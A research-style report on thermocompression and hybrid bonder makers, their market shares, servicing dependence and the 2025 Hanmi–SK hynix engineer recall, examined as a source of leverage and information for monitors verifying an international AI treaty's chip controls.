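# Packaging toolmakers as a source of leverage and information for monitors of an AI treaty

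## What packaging toolmakers supply and what a treaty monitor would want from them

Semiconductor packaging is the stage of chip production after the wafers are finished. A packaging plant cuts each wafer into separate chips, called dies, connects the dies to one another or to a base, and encloses the result so that it can go onto a circuit board. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, depend on advanced packaging, which stacks chips or joins several in one package. The leading makers of bonders, the machines that make these connections, are a few firms in Korea, the Netherlands, Austria, Japan and Singapore.

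Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would restrict the most advanced AI work. Any such agreement needs a monitor, either an international body or one of the treaty parties, to check compliance. Most of the drafts would have the monitor track AI chips. A government trying to cheat could package accelerators at an undeclared site, but it would need bonders there, and bonders need calibration, replacement parts and software that their makers normally supply. That dependence may give the toolmakers leverage over the site and information about it, which the governments with authority over the toolmakers might be able to use.

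### From memory chips to an accelerator

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the common working memory of computers. Vertical connections run through the silicon of each die, and tiny solder joints called micro-bumps link it to the die below. The main tool for building the stack is the thermocompression bonder (TC bonder), which lines up each die over the stack, then presses and heats it until the joints hold. One badly placed die can spoil the good ones beneath it.

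Memory firms bond stacked dies in two ways. Samsung and Micron lay down a film with each die before pressing the die into place, which is called thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). Samsung adopted it to raise its yield, the share of stacks that work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Behind the HBM Competition, Their Own War'... TC Bonder Equipment Companies Clash*. SK hynix, the third large producer, uses a process called MR-MUF, which melts the solder joints of the stack together and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Bonders from Hanmi Semiconductor can serve both processes, according to Korean press reports cited by the market-research firm TrendForce. A monitor who learned only that a plant had bought a Hanmi machine would therefore not know which process the plant was running.

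The finished HBM stack must then be connected to the processor. In 2.5D packaging, the processor and several HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with short wires that carry data between them. The best-known version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which Nvidia and AMD use; Intel has a rival family called EMIB. This step also uses bonders. Hanmi showed five machines for it in September 2026 and had been supplying four of them to chipmakers and packaging contractors since late 2025 (조, 2026, *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화*, on the Korean news site Newspim). Another report that month described the first Korean 2.5D machines to pass a Taiwanese chipmaker's qualification for mass production (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*). Making a current accelerator therefore requires bonders twice, first to stack the memory and then to join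 the stack to the processor. A state that had smuggled in processor dies, or made its own, would still need a source of HBM and bonding capacity for at least the second step.

A newer machine, the hybrid bonder, joins copper surfaces directly, without bumps. This almost eliminates the gap between chips, making the stack thinner and data transfer faster. It also requires finer alignment. Hanwha Semitech, a Korean maker, claims a positioning error of 0.1 micrometres for its second-generation model, according to The Korea Herald (2026). It is unclear how soon hybrid bonders will displace TC bonders in memory plants. Samsung has sent customers HBM4 samples made by hybrid bonding and plans limited commercial use in the next version, HBM4E. Hanmi is aiming for mass production in 2029 or 2030. ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026) adds that JEDEC, the industry's standards body,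 is considering raising the height limit for HBM packages from 775 to about 900 micrometres, which could delay hybrid bonding by five years. Hanmi sells most of the world's TC bonders for HBM and gains from any delay, so its timetable deserves some caution. If a treaty took effect in the next few years, monitors would still find mostly TC bonders in memory plants.

### The makers and their home jurisdictions

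The latest market shares come from the research firm TechInsights. Hanmi published them in December 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) reproduces them. They cover revenue from TC bonders for HBM in the first nine months of 2025 and exclude hybrid bonders and the machines that attach HBM to processors.

| Maker | Country and known sites | Bonding products | Share of HBM TC bonder revenue, January–September 2025 (TechInsights) |
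|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | Korea; hybrid-bonder plant planned in Incheon | TC bonders for HBM and for 2.5D packaging; hybrid bonder in development | 71.2% |
| SEMES | Korea; subsidiary of Samsung | TC bonders; hybrid bonder in development | 13.1% |
| ASMPT | Singapore and Hong Kong | TC and hybrid bonders | 5.6% |
| Yamaha Robotics, including Shinkawa | Japan | TC bonders | 5.6% |
| Hanwha Semitech | Korea; Seongnam | TC bonders; second-generation hybrid bonder | No separate figure |
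| Toray Engineering | Japan | TC bonders | No separate figure |
| Kulicke and Soffa | Singapore | Wire bonders and TC bonders | No separate figure |
| BESI | Netherlands | Hybrid bonders | Outside the count |
| EV Group | Austria | Wafer bonders, including hybrid | Outside the count |

A home jurisdiction is a state whose law binds a toolmaker because the firm is incorporated, is managed or manufactures there. Those can be three different states, so the country in the table is only a first guess at whose law applies. ASMPT, which has ties to both Singapore and Hong Kong, is the hardest to assign. Hanmi and SEMES, both Korean, together took 84.3% of the revenue, so a scheme that relied on makers of TC bonders could do little without South Korea's cooperation.

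If Hanmi's $247.7 million is 71.2% of the market, the whole market is worth about $348 million, and firms other than the four named share 4.5% of it, or about $16 million. Yet Hanwha Semitech reported TC bonder sales of more than 90 billion won for 2025, which The Korea Herald converts to $68 million. Either most of those sales fell in the last quarter or the two sources count sales differently. Hanwha's position has since strengthened, and Fan (2026), in *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable*, credits TC bonders with the firm's return to profit in the second quarter of 2026.

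A year's revenue is also a poor guide to the machines already installed in factories. As late as 2024, Toray and Shinkawa supplied more of Samsung's TC bonders than SEMES did. A monitor interested in installed machines would want older Japanese sales records as well as recent Korean ones.

Some of the new machines are going to places where a monitor would most want to track them. In April 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a Korean report that Chinese memory makers could already mass-produce the older HBM2 and HBM2E generations and that their orders for TC bonders were rising. A year later, according to ZDNet Korea, Hanmi was preparing to ship 2.5D bonders to chipmakers in China and Taiwan that had asked for them.

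### Denial and observation

A monitor could want two different things from a toolmaker, denial and observation. Denial means that the maker withholds service, parts and software, so the machine stops or begins to produce scrap. Observation means that the monitor obtains what the maker learns, while servicing a machine, about where it is and how it is used.

Denial depends on the unserviced running time, meaning how long a machine keeps producing acceptable output after its maker stops supplying service, parts and software. If a bonder fails within weeks, withdrawing service is close to switching it off. If it runs for two years on stored spares, withdrawal takes effect slowly, and a determined government could plan around it. Observation depends on facts such as what the visiting engineer writes down, whether the machine sends operating data (telemetry) to its maker, and whether the owner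 can block or falsify either.

A toolmaker can have leverage over a machine without having information about it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a bonder needs a new heater every few months and only its maker produces them, but a distributor buys the heaters in bulk and never names the final customer. The maker could stop the bonder by withholding heaters, but wouldn't know where it is. Or suppose a bonder reports to its maker every night but would run for years with the cable unplugged. The maker would know a great deal about the bonder until the owner unplugged the cable, but would have no way to stop it.

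Using toolmakers as leverage can also conflict with using them as a source of information. In April 2025 Hanmi recalled about 60 engineers from SK hynix; TrendForce notes that many saw the move as a protest against the memory maker's purchases from Hanwha. Whatever its effect on production, the recall also removed people who could observe the production lines. A monitor that ordered a boycott would lose the same source of information.

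Observation and denial also differ in timing, since observation is most useful before anyone suspects a violation and denial is useful only afterwards. An owner who wants to hide a packaging line will not call the toolmaker for service, so the useful signal may be that the owner of a bonder with a known serial number has stopped ordering parts for it. But that owner may have scrapped or sold the machine, found another parts supplier, or kept it for spares, so the missing orders would only give an inspector a reason to ask to see the bonder.

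Even weak leads have some value, because chips are hard to find after they leave the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count in which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. The paper attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and the remainder to smaller firms and unknown owners. It also argues that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden data centres will be the first part of a verification regime to become intractable. Few plants can do the necessary packaging, so the chips are easier to count there than later.

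### Four legal tests for a government

A toolmaker will rarely give up customers or reveal their secrets just because a monitor asks, so its cooperation depends a good deal on what its home jurisdiction can order it to do. That depends mostly on the answers to four questions.

1. Can the government license the tool? If it can require permission before a bonder leaves the country, it can refuse, and it can make the exporter name the buyer and the destination. This power has no grip on machines that have already gone.
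2. Can it license service and parts? Denial of installed machines rests on this power. It has to cover spare parts, software updates and the advice of an engineer, including an engineer who works for a subsidiary in the customer's own country and carries nothing across a border.
3. Can it demand records on tools already installed, including those of foreign subsidiaries? An export licence records where a bonder was going on the day it shipped. Service logs and parts orders may show where it is now, but a local office abroad may hold them, under a local law that forbids their release.
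4. Can it pass the records to an international body? Officials often collect business information under a promise of confidentiality. A ministry could know exactly where every bonder stands and still have no lawful way to tell the monitor.

Denial depends on the first two questions, which concern licensing power. Observation depends on the third, which concerns information power, and on the fourth, because a ministry's records don't help a monitor unless the ministry shares them. A state may well pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a state that licenses every new bonder but cannot ask about old ones would have a precise list of recent shipments but no record of the machines installed earlier.

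### What the treaty proposals ask of suppliers

Proposals for AI treaties focus much more on chip production than on the companies that make the tools for it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking of chip production, three include inspections of chip plants, and two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. Their comparison has no category for servicing by toolmakers.

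The fullest legal text for an AI treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. A research paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also contains a version of the draft treaty text. The online draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The draft's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment covers machines that "fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips" and lists advanced-packaging equipment, so it clearly includes bonders.

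Article VI requires the ISIA to monitor production, from the making of HBM and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly, and halts AI chip production at any plant where monitoring is not feasible. It also forbids any party to sell or transfer chipmaking equipment unless the ISIA authorises and tracks the transaction. Chip transfers between treaty parties have a presumption of approval, but the decision on equipment depends on the risk that the receiving state will divert the machine or leave the treaty. Transfers to states outside the treaty have a presumption of denial. These rules would give a monitor a record of each authorised bonder shipment from the day the treaty began, and they amount to a strong version of the first legal test.

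Other papers also describe controls on equipment sales, but in less detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a shared list of states to which parties would not export AI chips and major components without an international licence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes restrictions on critical equipment and materials, such as lithography machines and silicon wafers, among its options. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes letting chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification regime, partly because a narrow supply chain leaves fewer plants to monitor.

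*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors estimate the maximum number of chips a plant could make by counting its lithography machines or measuring its floor area. Counting bonders should give a similar limit for HBM stacks, though the paper does not extend the method to them. The paper also proposes searching customs data for unusual movements of hardware and equipment. It cites as a precedent Blue Lantern, a United States programme that checks on exported defence goods before and after shipment. The checks after shipment are the closest the paper comes to observing a machine in use, but government officials carry them out, not the manufacturer.

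The proposals are less detailed about records held by the suppliers themselves. Scher and Thiergart would require key firms in the chip supply chain to register their production facilities, and firms to document the transfer and storage of components. They judge the registry feasible within a year and the documentation within one to three years, assuming very strong political will, but have low confidence in most of these estimates. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines states notifying an international organisation of their AI chips "and of the machines that make them", with regular updates. This duty would cover installed bonders if the treaty's list of machines included them, but it falls on the state that has the machine, which also has a motive to leave one out. A monitor could check the state's declaration against a toolmaker's own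 list.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to covering the toolmakers. It sorts controlled goods into tiers, one of which is advanced packaging equipment, meaning hybrid bonders and the machines that produce HBM. It proposes verifying the controls through tracking tags on physical parts, audits of supply-chain documents and on-site inspections of suppliers as well as chip plants. Inspectors at a bonder factory could presumably read the order book. Another tier covers critical components and consumables, but it lists items used in wafer production, such as photomasks and process gases, and omits the nozzles and heaters of a bonder.

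People are the remaining channel. Article X of the draft treaty protects whistleblowers, including those who work for suppliers, and voids any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. A field engineer who noticed bonders at an undeclared site could go to the ISIA, whose Executive Council could then order an inspection by majority vote, with access due within 24 hours. The article protects an engineer who chooses to speak but doesn't require the firm to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also relies on people for part of its scheme. Three of its six layers of verification are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. One stated goal is to ensure that nobody has hidden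 data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten credit the scheme with tracking chip production too, but none of the six layers is a report from a toolmaker.

None of the four main proposals explicitly covers servicing. Article VI of the draft treaty does not mention maintenance, spare parts or software for chipmaking machines, although the ISIA might interpret the article's undefined phrase "key inputs to chip production" broadly enough to include them. Servicing is also absent from the measures that Scher and Thiergart list for locating AI chips, the ten methods of Wasil and colleagues, and the six layers of Baker and colleagues.

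The gap matters most for the draft treaty because of a risk its drafters raise in their notes on Article VI. A country could join the treaty, build up a chip supply chain with the other parties' approval, and then withdraw. The drafters treat equipment more strictly than chips for this reason, since chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can go on making them for many. By the time the country withdrew, its bonders would be installed and paid for, so a rule about shipping them would come too late. The other parties would still control the makers' service, parts and software for as long as the machines needed them.

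## Calibration, parts and running life of a thermocompression bonder

A TC bonder repeats a cycle of a few seconds millions of times a year. In each cycle, it has to hold a die within a few micrometres of its target and heat it evenly to within a few degrees. How long the bonder can run without outside service depends on how fast it drifts out of those limits and whether the owner's technicians can correct the drift.

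### One bond from pick-up to release

The cycle starts when a pick tool lifts a die off the tape that holds the cut wafer, turns it over and passes it to the bond head, the moving part that holds, aligns, heats and presses the die. *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, a 2014 paper by Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues at Kulicke and Soffa, describes each phase of the cycle. If the die carries a film, the paper limits the bond head to about 80 °C during the handover, since a hotter head can melt the film or stick it to the pick tool. The firm's 2016 slides, *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*, report a way to do the handover at 150 °C. Contamination is a risk from the handover onward. If a die is thinner than about 100 micrometres, surplus paste or film can creep over its edge and foul the bonding tool. Memory dies are about half that thickness.

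Cameras then look up at the die and down at the place where it will go. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the data sheet for a Dutch TC bonder, gives a placement error of at most 2 micrometres "@ 3 sigma", or in about 997 of every 1,000 placements. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor page, lists the same figure for Hanmi's bonders, with 1.5 micrometres as an option on some models. ASMPT (2026) quotes 2 micrometres for a machine it describes as proven on 16-layer HBM stacks. The HBM-type test stack in *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) had bumps 20 micrometres wide, with their centres 40 micrometres apart, so an error of 2 micrometres would move a bump by a tenth of its width.

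The head slows for the last part of its descent so that the film or paste can flow and fill the gaps. A tilted die touches down on one edge first, so Besi's machine keeps the two faces parallel to within 2 micrometres over 10 millimetres, an angle of about a hundredth of a degree. Two small actuators correct the tilt automatically.

Next the heater takes the die to about 280 °C at around 200 °C per second. The whole die has to heat evenly. Besi allows a spread of 5 °C either way, and Colosimo and colleagues measured about the same in the middle of the ramp and 2 °C at the top. Too little heat leaves a cold joint that doesn't conduct properly, and too much lets the solder run out of the joint. When Colosimo and colleagues stacked four thin dies without filler between them, they succeeded only with ramps near 200 °C per second. At about 100 °C per second, some of the lower joints melted again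 whenever the top layer bonded well. A heater that had lost half its speed would ruin such a stack even if it still reached the right temperature. Film leaves the maker even less freedom. *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* warns that pressure, heating profile and the film's flow and curing need tuning together, or voids can form around the bumps.

Besi's bond head can press with a force of 3 to 250 newtons, and Kulicke and Soffa's 2016 specification gives a force accuracy of 0.25 newtons or 1%, whichever is larger. Once the solder softens, though, it is better for the machine to control the head's height than its force. But the head expands as it heats, which pushes the die down into the molten solder. *Methods of operating bonding machines for bonding semiconductor elements, and bonding machines* (Wasserman, Schmidt-Lange and Colosimo, 2015), a Kulicke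 and Soffa patent, describes a remedy. The machine runs a trial heating cycle with the head against a fixed surface and records how much the head expands at each moment. In later bonds it raises the head by the same amount, making perhaps a hundred or a thousand small corrections a second.

Air then cools the head, which must hold the die still until the solder solidifies. The vacuum then releases the die, and the head returns for the next one. In the slides' example of a film process, heating took 40% of the cycle and cooling 31%, so a bonder spends most of its time changing the temperature of one small part.

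This description fits the film process, TC-NCF. In SK hynix's MR-MUF, the solder melts only in a later step, so the bonder's heater is presumably under less stress. If so, the same machine could run longer without its maker's help in a plant that uses MR-MUF than in one that uses TC-NCF.

### What the owner can do and what needs the maker

The owner can already do much of the routine calibration. Besi's bonder sets up its tilt automatically and needs only one kit for its accuracy self-check. Technicians can carry a portable temperature sensor from one machine to the next, which also keeps the machines consistent with each other. The sensor's stated range ends at 240 °C, below the peak temperature of a typical bond, so it cannot verify the whole ramp. The machine in the patent by Wasserman and colleagues can repeat its trial cycle at a built-in calibration station, and can even start a recalibration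 by itself when force or temperature strays too far. Cleaning takes less skill. A Miyachi Europe manual for a simpler heated bonding tool calls for daily cleaning and a daily flatness check, done by pressing the tool onto pressure-sensitive paper. A well-run fleet is therefore unlikely to drift out of calibration within weeks of the maker's engineers leaving, as long as the owner keeps the kits and sensors in order.

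Repairs are more likely to need the maker's fixtures, passwords or software. After a technician replaces a camera, a motion stage or a controller, the machine has to be recalibrated to the exact positions of its parts relative to one another. That may take a reference piece from the maker (Kulicke and Soffa states accuracy for glass test dies as well as for finished bonds) and a level of software access that ordinary users lack. Besi sells an option to configure user levels, which shows that its software can restrict functions, but not that Besi keeps any of them for its own engineers. Paroteq, a German maker of small pick-and-place machines, tells users to contact the manufacturer immediately about any fault that its manual doesn't cover. Makers also supply advice. Finetech's *We go the extra mile* offers customers of its bonders help with process design as well as spare parts and loan modules.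 The evidence on repairs is the thinnest of all, because data sheets and patents describe what a machine can do, and only a service manual would show who may repair it.

The heater is the part most likely to be available only from the maker. *Bond Head Assemblies, Thermocompression Bonding Systems* (2017), a Kulicke and Soffa patent application, shows why a generic replacement would be hard to fit. In one version, springy titanium clamps hold a thin ceramic heater from several sides, so that it expands evenly and its centre does not move. The base beneath it insulates the rest of the head, carries channels for the cooling fluid and the vacuum, and receives the electrical contacts. A substitute would have to match the original in shape, expansion and electrical behaviour, and on a machine like Besi's its face would have to be flat to about a micrometre. Motion-control boards and their software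 are probably just as hard to copy. The bonding tool that touches the die looks easier, since in another version of the design it is a separate piece held against the heater by vacuum. A patent shows that a part is specific to one machine, but others may still be able to make it. A large memory firm or a state programme might well produce a working copy of the heater after some months of failed attempts.

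Buying a competitor's bonder is slow too, even for a customer every maker wants to serve. ZDNet Korea's *삼성전자, ASMPT와 HBM TC본더 평가...공급망 다변화 지속* (2026) reports that Samsung was assessing a TC bonder from ASMPT. The two firms ran laboratory demonstrations up to March 2026, then agreed to test a machine's performance and reliability on a production line. Even after that test, Samsung might not buy.

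### Older flip-chip bonders and newer hybrid bonders

Older bonders probably last longer without their makers' support, partly because they were less precise to begin with. Besi's comparison of its own products lists a precision of 5 micrometres for a flip-chip bonder and 2 for the TC machine. The research centre C2MI lists one bonder at 10 micrometres and another at 3, and mentions automatic correction for thermal changes only for the second. Documentation for old machines is also available. Anyone can download a manual for the K&S 4124, an early wire bonder from Kulicke and Soffa, that explains its adjustments and includes drawings of its main assemblies. F&S Bondtec (2020) supplies a list of recommended spare parts with one of its wire bonders.

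A second-hand market would add machines to strip for parts, and independent repairers would add expertise. It is unclear how much of either exists for HBM bonders, but the pool must be small. ASMPT says a little over 500 of its TC bonding systems are used in mass production worldwide, and their owners have little reason to sell while demand for HBM is so high.

A state could not easily go back to using the older machines. Colosimo and colleagues wrote in 2014 that standard flip-chip bonding fails when connections are less than about 100 micrometres apart, and those in the test stack described above were 40 micrometres apart. SK hynix has since made a form of mass reflow work for HBM, but it still buys TC bonders to build the stacks.

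Hybrid bonders probably depend most on service. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) reports that the target for modern machines is placement within 50 nanometres, forty times finer than the usual TC figure, and that yield falls steeply as placement gets worse. Thermal drift and inconsistency in the pick-up tool use up part of that allowance. Drift that a TC bonder would tolerate for months could therefore make a hybrid bonder unusable.

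### Why output falls before the machines stop

If a bonder's heater begins to warm the die unevenly, technicians can compensate by holding the die at its peak temperature a little longer, so that heat reaches every joint, but this slows production. In Kulicke and Soffa's 2016 figures, a machine with two heads bonded 1,236 film-covered dies an hour, or one every 5.8 seconds per head. One extra second per bond would cut output by 15%, to about 1,050 dies an hour.

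The owner can also decide to accept more scrap. Besi's machine stops and raises an alarm when a process variable leaves its preset window, and a wider window would keep the machine running with more bad joints. In HBM, the effect of bad joints compounds with each layer. If failures are independent, about 89% of twelve-die stacks will be good when 99% of bonds succeed, but only about 78% when 98% succeed. A plant with X-ray inspection can detect voids, misalignment and solder that has failed to wet the pad, see which fault is becoming more common, and adjust for it.

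Eventually a part fails outright and the storeroom has no replacement, so the plant takes one from a machine that has already stopped for a different reason, a practice known as cannibalisation. Bonders with several heads (Besi's has two and some of Hanmi's have four) may lose capacity in smaller steps, if their software lets them run with one head not working. From outside, the plant would appear to make fewer good stacks each quarter, with no clear date on which the boycott took effect.

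### An illustrative fleet of 100 bonders

This example uses assumed numbers to show how a fleet of bonders decays. A plant has 100 identical bonders when all supply from the maker ends. Each bonder needs three parts that only the maker produces: a heater, a camera and a control board. Each kind of part fails at an average rate of 0.2 per running machine per year, and the plant has 10 spares of each kind. Technicians can fit any part without the maker's help, and parts in a stopped machine don't deteriorate.

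With all 100 machines running, 20 parts of each kind fail in a year, so the spares last six months. After that, without cannibalisation, every failure stops a machine. The three kinds of part each fail at a rate of 0.2 per machine per year, so the combined rate is 0.6, and the number of machines still running after *t* years is 100 × e^(−0.6(*t* − 0.5)).

Cannibalisation helps only if more than one kind of part fails, because a bonder that stopped when its heater failed has no working heater to spare. With three kinds of part, that bonder's camera and control board can still be used in other machines. The plant then loses one machine instead of three after one heater failure, one camera failure and one board failure. In the ideal case the decay rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the number running is 100 × e^(−0.2(*t* − 0.5)).

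| Case | Still running, without cannibalisation | Still running, with cannibalisation |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 74 | 90 |
| After two years | 41 | 74 |
| After three years | 22 | 61 |
| Three years, failure rate halved to 0.1 | 55 | 82 |
| Three years, failure rate doubled to 0.4 | 4 | 33 |
| Three years, 5 spares of each kind | 19 | 58 |
| Three years, 20 spares of each kind | 30 | 67 |

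Measured as the time until half the fleet has stopped, unserviced running time is about 20 months without cannibalisation and about four years with it. The real figure would probably lie between the two, because one kind of part usually fails more often than the others, and the shortage of that part would determine how quickly machines stopped. The four-year figure also assumes that technicians can move parts freely between machines. If the software accepted a transplanted control board only after the maker had authorised it, the running time would be closer to 20 months.

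The number of machines still working after three years depends most on the failure rate. At half the assumed rate, 55 survive without cannibalisation and 82 with it; at double the rate, 4 and 33 do. Varying the stock of spares over the same range makes a difference of at most 11 machines. The failure rate is also the hardest number to find. Besi advertises uptime above 95%, but that is a measure of availability, from which we can infer little about how long a heater lasts. At Besi's top speed each head would go through roughly four million heating cycles a year, so wear probably depends more on use than on age, and a plant that ran its bonders at half speed might make them last considerably longer. The makers could work out the failure rate from their records of how many heaters they ship per installed machine.

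Spares have a modest effect in the table only because the assumed stocks are small. Sixty spares of each kind, 180 parts in all, would keep the fleet running for three years. A government that expected a boycott could order them beforehand, so a monitor would have good reason to ask any maker about an order of that size.

Even a badly reduced fleet can produce a lot. A slow bonder that places 300 dies an hour, the low end of the normal industry speed that Colosimo and colleagues gave in 2014, would place about 1.3 million dies a year if it ran half the time. An accelerator with eight HBM stacks of twelve memory dies needs 96 placements, so one such bonder could stack the memory for more than 13,000 accelerators a year, before scrap. The 22 bonders left after three years in the worse of the two base cases could stack enough for about 300,000. Withdrawing service from a fleet this large would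 take many years to work against a state that needed only tens of thousands of accelerators, unless yields collapsed first.

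## Hanmi's withdrawal of engineers from SK hynix in 2025

In April 2025 Hanmi Semiconductor recalled its service engineers from SK hynix, its most important customer. They had returned by the end of May. DIGITIMES, in *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers*, called the recall unprecedented for the chip-equipment industry. It was a small real-world test of what happens when a leading HBM producer loses the engineers who maintain its bonders, although neither firm intended it as one or published any results.

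### From sole supplier to recall

Hanmi and SK hynix began working together on HBM in 2015, and Hanmi has supplied SK hynix with TC bonders since 2017. In June 2024 Hanmi announced an SK hynix order worth 149.9 billion won (about $110 million). The order equalled 94% of Hanmi's sales in the previous year, as Hwang reported in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins $110 mn HBM equipment order from SK Hynix* (2024), and brought SK hynix's total orders for that model to 358.7 billion won.

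Hanmi then built a service team just for SK hynix. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Dedicated A/S Team for SK Hynix* reports that the team had more than 40 specialists and 25 vehicles in September 2024. By April 2025, about 60 Hanmi engineers were working at SK hynix. A later industry estimate put the price of a bonder at roughly 3 billion won. At that price, the orders up to June 2024 would amount to about 120 machines, or one engineer for every two machines. The ratio is rough, since earlier machines may have cost less, but it suggests that TC bonders get a lot of attention from their maker.

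Accounts differ on whether Hanmi was still the only supplier. DIGITIMES described it as the exclusive supplier until SK hynix turned to Hanwha Semitech in March 2025. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), which relays the Korean trade paper The Elec, ASMPT had won an order for dozens of bonders in October 2024. If so, SK hynix had machines from a second maker before the quarrel began.

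Hanmi sued Hanwha over TC bonder patents in December 2024. SK hynix signed its first contract with Hanwha on 14 March 2025 and another later that month. Each was worth 21 billion won, and together they covered 12 machines. On 17 March, Hanmi's chief executive, Kwak Dong-shin, said that Hanwha was well behind in technology and would end up with only small orders. Hanmi's shares fell to their lowest price in a year on 31 March. *Hanmi Semiconductor Hits New Low Amid 'Competitor Emergence'*, in The Asia Business Daily, attributed the fall to fears for Hanmi's near-monopoly.

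Hanmi reportedly responded first by raising its equipment prices. Chen and Hsiao, in *Hanmi Semiconductor hikes key HBM equipment price, likely impacts SK Hynix*, date a 25% rise to 1 April. The Elec put the rise at 25–28%, and Tsai and Ke, in *Hanmi hikes TCB equipment prices by nearly 30% for SK Hynix*, add that it was the first since 2017. Hanmi also started charging for maintenance that it had previously done for free.

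*The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025) relays a report that Hanmi then removed all its engineers from SK hynix's HBM line at Icheon, south-east of Seoul. The Elec suggested a more ordinary motive than protest at the Hanwha orders, which was that Hanmi wanted to concentrate on Micron. Micron had just ordered around 50 bonders and was considering 20 to 30 more. The two motives are compatible, since a full order book reduced the risk to Hanmi of offending SK hynix, its largest customer.

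In May SK hynix ordered from both suppliers, signing a third contract with Hanwha on 16 May and buying about 15 bonders from Hanmi for 42.8 billion won. Tsai and Wang reported on 28 May, in *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order*, that Hanmi had since confirmed its engineers' return. The date of the recall is uncertain, but an investors' news feed, AI Gossip (2025), already mentioned it on 17 April, so the engineers were away for about six weeks, give or take two. The feed also claimed that SK hynix's buyers had visited Hanmi's headquarters to plead with it, but neither company has confirmed this.

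The companies announced the contracts, the lawsuits and the engineers' return. The price rise, the maintenance charges, the figure of 60 engineers and the motives come from unnamed industry sources in the Korean press. The recall is better supported than those details, because Hanmi's confirmation that its engineers had returned implies that they had left.

### Whether production suffered

Korean reporting on the dispute documents no fall in SK hynix's HBM output or yield. Analysts cited by DIGITIMES warned that the conflict could damage South Korea's position in the HBM market, of which SK hynix held about 65%, but they described no damage to date. In December, TrendForce reported that SK hynix considered its mass production of twelve-layer HBM3E, the generation it was making during the dispute, a success.

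The reports say that Hanmi withdrew its engineers and began charging for maintenance, so it was presumably still willing to provide maintenance. They don't mention it withholding parts or software. The episode therefore tested the loss of resident engineers, a much milder measure than the complete cut-off a treaty monitor might want.

It is also unclear which jobs SK hynix's own technicians took over. Hanwha's description of its service staff at Icheon gives some idea of the work. They install and inspect new machines, help run the process, respond to unexpected faults and pass the customer's requests back to the designers (*Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*, The Asia Business Daily). Installation and design requests could have waited six weeks, but faults could not. SK hynix had been running Hanmi's bonders for eight years, so its technicians probably handled most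 faults themselves, though the coverage doesn't confirm this.

The six-week absence makes it unlikely that TC bonders stop within days of losing their maker's engineers. SK hynix was the largest HBM producer, and a general stoppage there would have been hard to hide from Nvidia, which was waiting for the memory. But SK hynix was an experienced owner that could probably still buy parts, and six weeks tells us very little about longer periods. In the illustrative fleet of 100 bonders, about seven parts would fail in that time, too few to exhaust the spares even if the maker had cut off everything. A fleet that could run unserviced for six months would look as healthy when the engineers returned as one that could run for four years.

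Smaller losses could also have gone unnoticed. SK hynix had good reason not to tell its customers about a dip in yield, and a few bad weeks might not show up in quarterly results. To learn more, a monitor would need the plant's records for April and May 2025, particularly how many dies each bonder placed per hour, how much scrap it produced and how long each repair took. Comparing Hanmi's machines with ASMPT's over the same weeks would be better still, because ASMPT's engineers had no reason to leave.

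### How SK hynix reduced its dependence

SK hynix had started to look for other suppliers before Hanmi recalled its engineers, and the recall gave it another reason to continue. In late April, TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) relayed a Korean report that SK hynix was reviewing alternatives for all the equipment it bought from Hanmi, not just TC bonders. The industry sources in that report thought the underlying reason was the coming change to hybrid bonding for 16-layer HBM, which would have weakened Hanmi's position even without the dispute.

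The table lists the orders with known values or quantities, starting the year before the dispute. Some of the later figures come from Hong (2026), *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, and BizHanKook's *Is HBM4 Mass Production Imminent?*

| Date of SK hynix's order | Supplier | Value, billion won | Machines | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Hanmi | 149.9 | Not stated | Company announcement |
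| October 2024 | ASMPT | Not stated | Dozens | No value reported |
| March 2025, two contracts | Hanwha | 42 | 12 | Company announcement |
| May 2025 | Hanwha | 38.5 | Not stated | Company's running total, less the March contracts |
| May 2025 | Hanmi | 42.8 | About 15 | Company announcement |
| November 2025 | ASMPT | About 30 | 7 | Unnamed sources |
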